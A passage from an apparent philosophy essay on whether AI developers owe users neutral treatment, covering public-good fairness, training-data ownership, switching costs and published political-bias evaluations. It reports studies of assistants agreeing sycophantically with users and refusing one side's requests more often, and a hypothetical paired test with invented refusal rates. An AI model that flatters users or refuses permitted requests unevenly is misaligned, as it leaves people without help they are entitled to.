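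Ownership may not be the only basis for such a duty. The company with the only sports ground within fifty miles owned its land, and the lacrosse players still seemed to have a complaint about the surcharge. Someone who thinks the duty requires coercion could say that the players had no real choice because they had nowhere else to go, while someone who thinks it requires public ownership would have to say that they were merely unlucky. Neither description seems quite right, which is some evidence that the players' dependence on the company is a separate ground for the duty. But dependence has to be shown separately for each provider, whereas if AI models were common property, everybody would have a claim on their developers at once, including people who never use an assistant.

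### When a voluntary scheme is unfair

In his 2022 chapter *Public Good Fairness*, Patten argues that a state can treat people unfairly by leaving everyone free not to pay for public goods. Economists use this term for things that are hard to withhold from people who have not paid, such as an open-air concert in a park that nobody can reasonably fence off. Patten also includes goods that require many people to take part, such as a shared weekly day off. If residents each chose a different day, friends and families would struggle to meet, and private agreements could hardly solve the problem for a whole society.

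A public good is essential if the state can justify it even to people who don't personally value it, and discretionary if the case for it rests on some people's wanting it. The political theorist David Miller, whom Patten's chapter honours, counts many things that express a community's identity, such as its language and architecture, as essential. Patten doubts this, saying the United States would still exist if English had to share its place with Spanish. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that people will stop supporting just institutions if the state neglects what they love. There may be a practical reason to give in to citizens who threaten to dismantle the welfare state unless the state protects their thatched cottages, but he compares this to giving in to blackmail.

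For discretionary goods, Rawls followed the economist Knut Wicksell, who held in effect that nobody should end up worse off. In Patten's example, a good costs $100, and three people expect to gain $75, $35 and nothing from it. Charging them $70, $30 and nothing would cover the cost without leaving anyone worse off.

The rule is hard to apply if people conceal what they want or do not trust others to contribute. Suppose that on a street of ten households, six each value a row of trees at $120 and the other four do not care about trees. The row costs $600.

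| Scheme | Cost to each household | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, and all six admit their interest | $100 for the six, nothing for the four | The street gets its trees, and the six gain $20 each |
| Voluntary, but two of the six pretend not to care | $150 for the remaining four who want trees | The four refuse to pay more than the trees are worth to them, so there are no trees |
| Compulsory, after a majority vote | $60 for all ten | The six gain $60 each, and the four who do not care lose $60 each |

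The compulsory scheme is unfair to the four households that do not care about trees. Patten thinks the failed voluntary scheme is also unfair, to the four that were willing to pay their share. He relies on Dworkin's idea that a fair price reflects what other people give up. A price of $150 is too high, because two of the households that refused to pay would have enjoyed the trees. Where people often refuse to pay for things they would enjoy, voluntary payment is biased against people whose aims require collective action and in favour of people with more individualistic aims.

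Patten concludes that the state has to balance the two kinds of unfairness. The case for compulsion strengthens as free-riding and mistrust increase, and as they raise costs more for willing contributors. It weakens as more people genuinely do not want the good and as the state would charge them more for it. He argues that justice sometimes requires the state to tax everyone for a good that only some value.

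The chapter is strong evidence that Patten's kind of fairness is not a disguised objection to coercion. Nobody forces the would-be tree planters to do anything, yet they lack a fair opportunity, and the fairest available policy may be compulsory. The chapter also complicates his earlier claim that privatization is the purest form of neutrality, a claim that supports the view that only the state owes neutral treatment. But it does not shift the duty to private companies, because no nursery has wronged the street's residents by selling trees at their normal price, and only a public authority can make everyone contribute.

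Bieber and de Jongh (2023), in *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*, go further than Patten in weakening the objection to compulsory payment. They argue that the line between essential and discretionary goods is intractable and that governments often provide things that serve both purposes, so people who honestly do not want a good have less to complain about than philosophers commonly assume. That might answer De Vries's sports-haters when a playing field also improves public health, but cricketers would still have a complaint if the town let only softball players use the field.

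### Subscribers, free users and taxpayers

Subscribing to an AI assistant is voluntary, and people who think a subscription is not worth the price can cancel it. Paying users therefore seem to satisfy the benefit criterion without further argument.

This is a little too quick. Patten reports that Miller thinks a scheme can be unfair even if everyone gains, because some people may pay a large share of the cost for a small benefit. In the three-person example, charging $65 and $35 would leave nobody worse off, but the first person would get the whole gain. Two subscribers who pay the same monthly fee may be in a similar position if one gets much better help with religious questions.

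Still, Miller is asking how a community should divide a cost among its members, whereas ordinary sellers do not have to ensure that all their customers enjoy a product equally. A cinema charges everyone the same for a film, even though some love it and others do not enjoy it. The subscriber has a better complaint if the company gave him less than it had offered everyone, as happened to the neglected student in the evening class, but that complaint requires neither coercion nor public ownership.

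People who use an assistant for free are more like the opera audience, since investors, advertisers or paying customers cover the cost. If a company gives Catholics better free help than atheists, it distributes a privately funded gift unequally. If its investors have more than a fair share of wealth, the public has a complaint about the distribution of wealth, and taxing the investors would address that more directly than making the assistant neutral.

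Public subsidies for AI bring back compulsion, because taxpayers have to fund them. Many US states exempt data centres from sales tax, and governments paid for much of the university research behind modern AI. An atheist whose taxes support an assistant that favours Catholicism can make the same complaint as the taxpayer who had no interest in lacrosse. She should complain to the government first, because it chose to spend the money without asking for neutrality in return.

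Governments attach conditions to research money, but these usually don't require equal help. For example, under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, American universities and small companies can own inventions they make with federal funds. The government keeps a licence to use each invention, and it can require the owner to license others if the owner fails to put the invention to practical use. These terms protect access to the inventions. A state that uses an assistant in its schools or benefit offices has to demand more, because the assistant becomes part of how the state treats its citizens. But a tax break for a data centre does not make the company's whole business public property, any more than a small-business grant makes a bakery public property.

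### Who owns a model built from everyone's writing

The most ambitious claim to common ownership is based on the training text. Developers train language models on books, encyclopedias, news and online discussions written by millions of people, most of whom gave no specific permission. If that makes a model partly theirs, its developer might be like the trustee of the fund, with a duty not to favour some owners over others.

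Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth defended a claim of this kind in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023). They argued that developers build on public data and infrastructure, have no process for returning value to the people who produced the data, and may damage the commons they rely on. Among other remedies, they proposed that companies contribute good data to the commons and share ownership with people who supply data for later stages of training. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of such damage. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

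The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey took the other side in *Fair Learning* (2021), arguing that the law should usually let AI systems copy works to learn from them, because copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas. They also thought it impractical to get a licence from every owner of works in a huge training set. People learn from one another in much the same way. A novelist who has read a thousand novels doesn't owe their writers a share of what she earns from her own books, only the price of theirs.

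Nozick asked whether someone who pours their can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. By analogy, the writer of a single forum post among trillions of words seems to have no claim. But this is a weak reply to a collective claim, because the writers together supplied nearly all the text. Lemley and Casey's argument doesn't fully answer the collective claim either, since a company can act lawfully and still owe people something. It is therefore worth asking what would satisfy the public's claim if it has one.

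Courts have so far treated such claims as matters of permission and money. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books it bought for training was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, but the settlement gave authors no say in how Claude answers questions.

Payment is also a better response than equal accommodation to a claim based on contribution. Catholics have written far more than Bahá'ís, and English speakers far more than Slovene speakers. If a developer owed people help in proportion to their contribution, it would have to favour the traditions with the largest literatures, and it would owe nothing to someone who had never published anything. Patten bases neutrality on self-determination, which matters to people whatever they have contributed.

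A defender could say instead that human writing is an inheritance in which everyone has an equal share. This gives the Bahá'í as strong a claim as the Catholic, but it leaves open what kind of ownership they share. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished common ownership, under which anybody may use a thing without asking, from joint ownership, under which nobody may use it unless the others agree. Books out of copyright are common property. A Catholic press can print Augustine with a devout commentary, an atheist press can do so with a hostile one, and neither has to be neutral. A town field is more like joint property, because people cannot play softball and cricket on it at the same time and somebody has to decide for everyone. Training a model on a text leaves the text available to others, so there is less reason to treat the text like the field.

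Even joint owners could take their share in money. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A similar dividend from AI profits would be a form of privatization, letting a Catholic pay for a retreat and an atheist buy philosophy books. A developer could also release its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and let every group adapt the model. The common-ownership claim supports payment or access to the model more naturally than a duty to make one assistant equally helpful to everyone.

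However, a company can voluntarily take on a trustee's duties, whoever owns the text its models are trained on. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must act for another's benefit, so a company that describes itself this way cannot easily claim that it may use its models as it likes. The promise is too general to settle how an assistant should answer a doubting Catholic, but it gives him a better argument for even-handed help than the fact that his old forum posts may be in the training text.

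## Whether people depend on AI assistants in the way the argument requires

The most plausible case for a private duty of neutral treatment covers only a provider whose service matters for pursuing people's aims, whose users would find it hard to leave, and which presents itself as serving everyone. Having many users is not enough, because people can use a service without depending on it. Whether AI developers meet these conditions is a question of fact. There is fairly good evidence about what people use assistants for, but much less about how hard it would be for them to switch.

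### What people ask assistants about

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most popular assistant. According to the research firm Sacra, OpenAI's consumer product lead said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported that more than 100 million of them pay. The total may be somewhat too high because OpenAI's method can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

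Most of this use has little to do with how to live. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT carry out a task, such as editing or coding. Outside work, they mostly ask for information or clarification. In a 2025 study, OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard drew on 1.5 million conversations and classed only 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships or personal reflection. An assistant tidying a spreadsheet has little chance to favour one conception of the good.

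Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks more closely at advice. The researchers sampled a million conversations with Claude and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. Using a classifier, they found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 38,000 of these, or 6 percent. Of those 38,000, 27 percent were about health, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. Five other domains, including parenting, ethics and spirituality, brought the total to 98 percent. Politics had no domain of its own, so people probably don't often ask Claude how to vote.

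The 6 percent figure omits some relevant conversations because the researchers excluded requests for facts or general opinions. A woman who asks what the Catholic Church teaches about divorce may be deciding whether to leave her husband, but the researchers would not have counted her question. Even at 6 percent, if ChatGPT's users resembled Claude's and each had only one conversation a week, they would seek personal guidance in about 70 million of those conversations, including more than 8 million about relationships.

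Some of these people have few alternatives. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. Only 22 percent mentioned looking for support elsewhere, though others may have done so without telling Claude.

The same study shows that users can get poor help on important matters without the developer treating anyone unequally. The researchers classed 9 percent of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, meaning Claude agreed with the user too readily. The figure was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. An assistant that told everyone what they wanted to hear might accommodate a would-be Catholic and a would-be atheist equally while advising both badly.

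### How hard it is to leave

The best evidence against dependence is that ChatGPT has been losing market share. Fortune (2026), using figures from the data firm Apptopia, reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in early 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. The two companies together still had about 70 percent of the market, down from about 84 percent. But ChatGPT's loss of about a third of its share in about a year suggests that its users can switch more easily than a water company's customers can.

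These figures don't prove that existing users find it easy to switch, since newcomers may simply have chosen Gemini. But other features of assistants suggest that switching is fairly easy. Most assistants have a free version, and anyone can put the same question to two of them. An assistant also doesn't become much more useful when one's friends use it, whereas many people stay on social networks they dislike because their friends are there.

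The main thing a user could lose by switching assistants is her history. Several assistants now draw on earlier conversations when they reply, so a woman who has spent a year telling one of them about her divorce, her health and her doubts about her faith would have to start again with another. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) suggests that people build up such histories quickly. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and EU law gives them a right to move data they have supplied from one service to another. The woman could also ask her old assistant for a summary and paste it into the new one, so switching is a nuisance but probably no worse than changing doctors.

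People may stay with an assistant more out of habit than because of their history with it. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion under a deal that made Google the default search engine on iPhones, although any owner could change the setting in seconds. Google would hardly have paid that much if it had expected most owners to change it. Assistants that come with a phone or office software may have the same advantage. Someone whose employer supplies only one assistant cannot choose another for work, but she can still use a different one on her own phone for personal questions, such as those about her marriage.

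Open-weight models give people another alternative to the assistants that developers offer. A diocese or a humanist association could adapt a model such as Llama or Qwen for its members. Few people own the equipment to run the largest of these models, so most would need someone else to host one, but the host doesn't have to be the company that built it.

People can also change an assistant's defaults without leaving it. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions, so a Catholic can ask for advice that takes Church teaching seriously. This works for preferences that people know they have, but the doubting Catholic whom the assistant told to pray cannot write an instruction to correct a leaning he hasn't noticed in the assistant. To find it, he would have to pose as an atheist with similar doubts, ask the equivalent question and compare the replies.

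For most people, leaving a particular assistant is not very hard. But someone who cannot afford a counsellor would find it much harder to do without assistants altogether, and being able to switch does little to help her if every assistant would give her the same slanted advice.

### Whether rival assistants differ

Researchers have studied assistants' political leanings far more than their religious ones. A political leaning does not by itself show unequal accommodation, because an assistant could favour higher taxes and still help Catholics and atheists equally. But the political studies do indicate how far competition has led assistants to differ.

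Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave seven models from different companies a dozen scales that political scientists use to place people between liberal and conservative. They also asked each model to estimate how a typical politically active American would answer. On average, the models' own answers were 13 percent more liberal than their estimates. ChatGPT's were 34 percent more liberal and DeepSeek's 15 percent, while Gemini had no measurable lean. All seven also ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity as moral principles.

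A model's guess about the public is a poor baseline, though Neuman and colleagues say that using the midpoint of each scale would give nearly the same result. Their evidence that fine-tuning increases the lean is weaker. They compared a small Llama model before and after fine-tuning and found the fine-tuned version 11 percent more liberal, averaged over the twelve scales. Most of that difference comes from one scale, on sexism, and without it the average is about 3 percent. The original version strongly agreed with every statement they quote from that scale and scored close to the maximum for right-wing authoritarianism, so it may have tended to agree with any statement it was given.

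Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than give opinions on them. They used whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person. Western models described figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than the other models did. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did.

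Models from the same country differed too. Gemini favoured figures with progressive views, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Each model graded its own output, so some of the differences may lie in what a model counts as a neutral tone. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

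Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes in 2025. Its results and those of the two earlier studies are not fully consistent.

| Study | Method | Gemini | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | Twelve ideology scales | No measurable lean | Among the most liberal | Not tested |
| Buyl and colleagues | Descriptions of political figures | Strongly progressive | Closer to Grok than to Gemini | Favours national priorities |
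| Brookings | Two political quizzes | Refused to answer | Left-leaning | Moved right on one quiz, liberal on the other |

The studies may disagree partly because they used different versions of each model, but their methods also matter. Buyl and colleagues point out that models answer direct questions inconsistently and that small changes in wording can alter the result. The Brookings researchers accept that quizzes oversimplify people's politics and cannot show how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. They asked each question three times, and one chatbot, Gab's Arya, varied its answers to 42.5 percent of them. A quiz score is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant would respond to someone whose marriage is failing.

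People who want an assistant with a different outlook can find one, but labels are not a reliable guide. Arya, which Gab built as a conservative alternative, gave conservative answers to almost every question. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, scored on the left in both quizzes, probably because it relies on the search company Perplexity. An assistant's outlook can also change quickly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called the answer idiotic, and a day later a new version named low birth rates instead.

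Switching companies does even less about differences between languages, because a Russian speaker who switches will probably keep writing in Russian. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model judged political figures differently when they changed the language of the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, found that models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces geopolitical bias to the later stages of training and concludes that the language of the prompt amplifies it. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English.

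In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, compares AI to the press. Journalism cannot be free of values, he says, so liberal democracies protect its freedom instead of requiring it to be neutral. He would like governments to do the same for AI and to prevent monopolies. His conclusion suits the view that only the state owes neutral treatment. It would be a good answer if people could tell assistants apart as easily as newspapers, but at the moment that takes a team of researchers and thousands of prompts.

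The models in the conversion study differed in how they treated atheism, so an atheist who gets poor help from one assistant could get better help from another, if she knew which to choose. A Jehovah's Witness, whose faith the models disfavoured on average, might have to try more assistants to find good help.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes minds

An assistant's political leanings matter more if they change its users' views. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants discussed unfamiliar political topics with a chatbot and used it to help divide a city's budget. Some got a liberal chatbot, some a conservative one, and the rest an unmodified one. Those who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its slant, even when it ran against their own party. Those who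 knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

The researchers had added those slants deliberately. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues studied the leanings models already have. They had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This setup is closer to ordinary use, although few people ask an assistant to discuss the candidates.

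In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. They told the models to be persuasive and trained some of them for it. The most persuasive setup moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one model's conversations remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

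Effects of this size are a good reason to care what assistants tell people, but they don't show that a developer has accommodated anyone unequally, because accommodation depends on the help given and not on its results. If an assistant gives a would-be Catholic and a would-be atheist equally careful replies, and more of its users become atheists because they find the arguments for atheism stronger, the developer has still treated both groups equally. An assistant that would argue equally well for either side could be both very persuasive and neutral.

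An assistant can also help people unequally without changing anyone's views. If the doubting Catholic ignores the advice to pray and leaves the Church anyway, the assistant has not influenced him, but it has still helped him less well than it helped the atheist. Researchers have to compare the replies the two receive to detect this, as the conversion study did. Experiments on persuasion are more relevant to Sarajlić's worry about powerful groups shaping people's aims.

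### How far the conditions hold

Assistants meet the condition of importance when people consult them about health, family or faith, but not when people want help with code or a covering letter. The main uncertainty is how much weight people give to the advice. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom that person would otherwise have asked. If interviews showed that most people treat an assistant's advice as one opinion among many, the case for a duty of neutrality would be weaker even for personal advice.

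The large developers present themselves as serving everyone. OpenAI says people should be able to treat access to AI as "a basic right", and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* describes ChatGPT to advertisers under the heading "Where decisions take shape". Gab, which is open about its conservative purpose, does not present itself as serving everyone. OpenAI could stop presenting itself that way by announcing an outlook, though it would owe its existing users fair warning.

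The argument is weakest on how hard it is to leave an assistant. Most people can currently leave any one assistant without losing much, so a duty based on dependence binds its developer only weakly. The duty would be stronger if one company regained the market share that ChatGPT had in early 2025 and made histories hard to move, or if phones came with an assistant that their owners could not replace. It would also be stronger if tests showed that all the leading assistants gave the same group worse help, because an atheist or a Jehovah's Witness who switched would then get the same poor advice from the next one, even though no single company had trapped them.

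## What neutral treatment would ask of an AI assistant

If the company behind a popular assistant owes its users neutral treatment, it has a pro tanto reason to give comparable help to people with rival conceptions of the good. That reason applies to everything the company controls: how it trains the model, what it writes in the system prompt and which settings users can change.

### Patten's three strategies as designs

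The simplest design is to train the assistant not to advise anyone about religion, but this could still help secular users more than religious ones. If a widow asks how to get through the first year, for example, the assistant might suggest exercise and a grief counsellor but never a priest or a mourning ritual. To avoid favouring secular users in this way, it would also have to turn down questions about grief, marriage and money, and the people who would lose most are those with nobody else to ask.

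Letting users choose the assistant's values is a better version of this strategy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that users and outside developers can override most of the guidelines in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the instruction to take an objective point of view among those that apply at the user's level. But settings do little for the doubting Catholic, who doesn't know what to correct. Developers also still have to set defaults, because the assistant needs some way of answering before the user has chosen anything.

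A developer could instead focus on help that serves almost any aim, as a fire department does. The assistant could tell both converts how their daily lives are likely to change, suggest ways to tell their families and offer some questions to think over. This is easy to check because the two replies should be nearly the same. It is also rather limited, since a would-be Catholic may want to know how adults join the Church, and a would-be atheist may want to know how other people cope with death without expecting an afterlife. Some advice is also less generic than it looks. "Trust your own feelings" suits a person who thinks we must each work out our own values, but not one who thinks scripture should correct our feelings.

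Evenhandedness would add the specific help. The would-be Catholic would get a parish and a reading list, and the would-be atheist a humanist group and an equally good reading list. This design is the most useful for users but the hardest for the developer to build because, as with squash courts and skateboard parks, somebody has to decide what counts as comparable. The number of checks also grows quickly. Comparing 100 outlooks as the conversion study did would take 9,900 requests, even with one question in one language.

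Patten allows in a footnote that the intentions behind policies or their effects might help a state choose between the three strategies. For an assistant, effects seem the better guide. Generic help makes sense when a user has said little about herself, but specific help is better once she has said which tradition matters to her. A developer could combine both with user settings without becoming less neutral.

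### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue in their paper on political neutrality that no AI system can be truly neutral. Most of their reasons do not apply to Patten's principle. If they did, a developer could never do what the duty requires.

Fisher and colleagues argue that the idea of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Patten can agree, because he derives neutrality from a value that he admits is not neutral. Near the end of their paper, they similarly allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on such values.

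They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderates hold a position too. This is a problem for an assistant that tries to stand in the middle, but one designed to give equal help can write equally good speeches for a socialist and a libertarian without its developer deciding what lies halfway between them. They are also right that doing nothing favours the stronger side, but that is a point about results, and Patten already accepts that equal treatment can have unequal results, as when softball does better than cricket on a field open to both.

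Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden. The first problem applies to neutrality of effects and the second to neutrality of justification. Treatment is easier to observe, especially in an assistant. A researcher can send an assistant the same request a thousand times with one word changed, but she can't rerun a town's budget with the cricketers and softball players swapped.

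Their technical arguments do carry over. The text and the human judgments that developers use in training contain biases, and nobody knows how to remove them all, so no developer will comply perfectly, but many duties can be met only in part. A model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so one that is neutral on average may still favour one side in a particular reply. A fire engine that reaches one synagogue late doesn't show that the city disfavours Jews, though a pattern of late arrivals would. Similarly, one bad reply to a doubting Catholic is weak evidence of unequal treatment, so the developer should look at many replies.

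Fisher and colleagues reject perfect neutrality and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern single replies, three concern the general behaviour of one system, and the last concerns the whole market.

| Technique | What happens | Is it neutral treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Yes, if it declines rival requests equally often |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | Yes, on the same condition |
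| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Usually, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | No, because the label leaves the help unequal |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers consistently whoever is asking, and treats similar topics alike | Yes, in most cases |
| Reflective neutrality | It takes on each user's own outlook | Yes, if it does so equally well for every outlook |
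| System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's leanings | No, but people can use the information to choose another assistant |
| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer assistants with different slants | Not by any one company, though the market as a whole may accommodate everyone |

Uniform neutrality comes closest to Patten's principle, but a developer can take it too far. A Catholic and a Muslim who ask how to fast need different answers, and giving both the Catholic answer would be uniform but not evenhanded. Reflective neutrality has the opposite fault. Fisher and colleagues warn that it may reinforce people's existing biases.

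The table also shows that an assistant can be neutral and nearly useless. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that many people think American broadcasters responded to the Fairness Doctrine, the old rule requiring contrasting views, by avoiding controversial subjects. A developer could likewise reduce its risk by refusing everybody. Patten's principle would not rule this out, so the objection has to rest on users' interest in getting good help.

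### What the developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. Neither company cites Patten, but one can ask whether their tests measure what he cares about.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A conservative version of the immigration question says that the country "is being invaded", while a liberal one refers to "racist border militarization". Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

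- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reports that bias was infrequent and mild. The worst scores for its older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the replies more than strongly worded conservative ones. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and it could still mean up to 100,000 such replies in every billion.

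This test measures dismissal, one-sided coverage and refusal, which matter in Patten's terms because they all affect how much help a user gets. It also measures whether a model states its own opinions, which often makes its help unequal but need not. The test compares each reply with a standard of objectivity, not with the reply that a user on the other side received. A model could therefore get a good average score while treating one side slightly worse on every topic, and this would show only if somebody compared the two sides' scores.

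Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the replies a model gives when people from opposite political sides ask for the same kind of help. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks that include persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A Claude model judged whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points.

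Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, which is an obvious worry, but GPT-5 agreed with that judge on 92 percent of a sample of pairs, whereas human raters agreed 85 percent of the time in a similar test. Both models could still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

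This is close to a test of neutral treatment, because it compares what two people get when they ask for equivalent things. Anthropic also measured how often models refused, which ranged from almost never for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4, and how often replies mentioned opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned them most often, in 46 percent of replies. But that figure is an average over both sides, so a model that added caveats only to conservative essays could get the same score.

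*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, ignoring human judgments, and assuming a single divide between American liberals and conservatives. The charge of secrecy is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and the instructions for its judges. The other criticisms are reasonable, and Anthropic itself says that it tested mainly American politics and only single replies.

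Both companies' written standards also go further on politics than on religion. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering political opinions unless asked, to use neutral terms and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that training aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version of that constitution, Claude should also be even-handed on political questions by default. The system card still has a section on political even-handedness. Adapting its method to religious conversion would be fairly easy, since Israelsen and colleagues have already shown how to write the prompts.

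Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI justifies neutrality mainly by fairness, as Patten does. Anthropic says that a slanted model fails to respect the user's independence, while OpenAI says that ChatGPT is useful only if people trust it to be objective. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. These motives don't count against the tests, since whether treatment is neutral doesn't depend on the reason for it.

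American procurement rules have yet another basis. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. The order covered the models that federal agencies buy, and the stated reason was that ideology makes a model's answers less accurate and reliable. A government may set such terms as a customer, whether or not a company owes its other users anything. The rules still give companies a reason to advertise their neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

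### Equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a different standard called maximum equal approval, inspired by Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model until conversations with it had no effect on how people vote, but that model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody.

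Stray and colleagues later made this precise. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. They first discard every answer for which some alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂. The first step matters because the gap is also small when both sides are equally dissatisfied.

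They tested the definition on 20 American policy disputes, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit and generated eight answers to each: the default answers of five models, one argued from each side, and a balanced one with a paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 people each rated four answers. On average, conservatives rated the balanced answers 0.68 and liberals rated them 0.69. GPT's default answers got 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals. Grok's got 0.60 and 0.61, which is almost equal but lower than both groups rated the balanced answers. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

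People rated answers that argued only for their own side at about 0.75, so balance lowered approval less than one might expect. But the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

Stray says his standard of maximum equal approval depends on the equal dignity of the people who hold a view, not on the view's merits. This is close to Patten's claim that the state owes neutrality to people. But approval measures how people react to the answers they get. If one group distrusts AI in general, a developer could equalise approval only by choosing answers that please that group more or the other group less. Patten's principle would give the developer no reason to do either.

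The ratings also cast doubt on asking people what is fair. When an answer changed from taking the rater's own side to presenting both, average agreement that it was "fair" fell by no more than 2 percent. People apparently found a one-sided answer in their favour about as fair as a balanced one. Requiring equal approval from both sides corrects for some of this, but it works best for public disputes with two clear sides. The doubting Catholic instead wants help with a personal decision, and an answer that most Catholics approved of might well be advice to pray.

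### A paired test for two converts

A developer could test how its assistant treats the two converts. For example, the developer could write 200 requests from lifelong atheists drawn to the Catholic Church, then rewrite each as a request from a lifelong Catholic drawn to atheism, keeping every other detail the same. Reviewers would record refusals, score the quality of each answer out of 10, and count warnings the user did not ask for.

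| Measure | Atheist drawn to Catholicism | Catholic drawn to atheism |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Average quality of the answers given | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Average quality, counting a refusal as 0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
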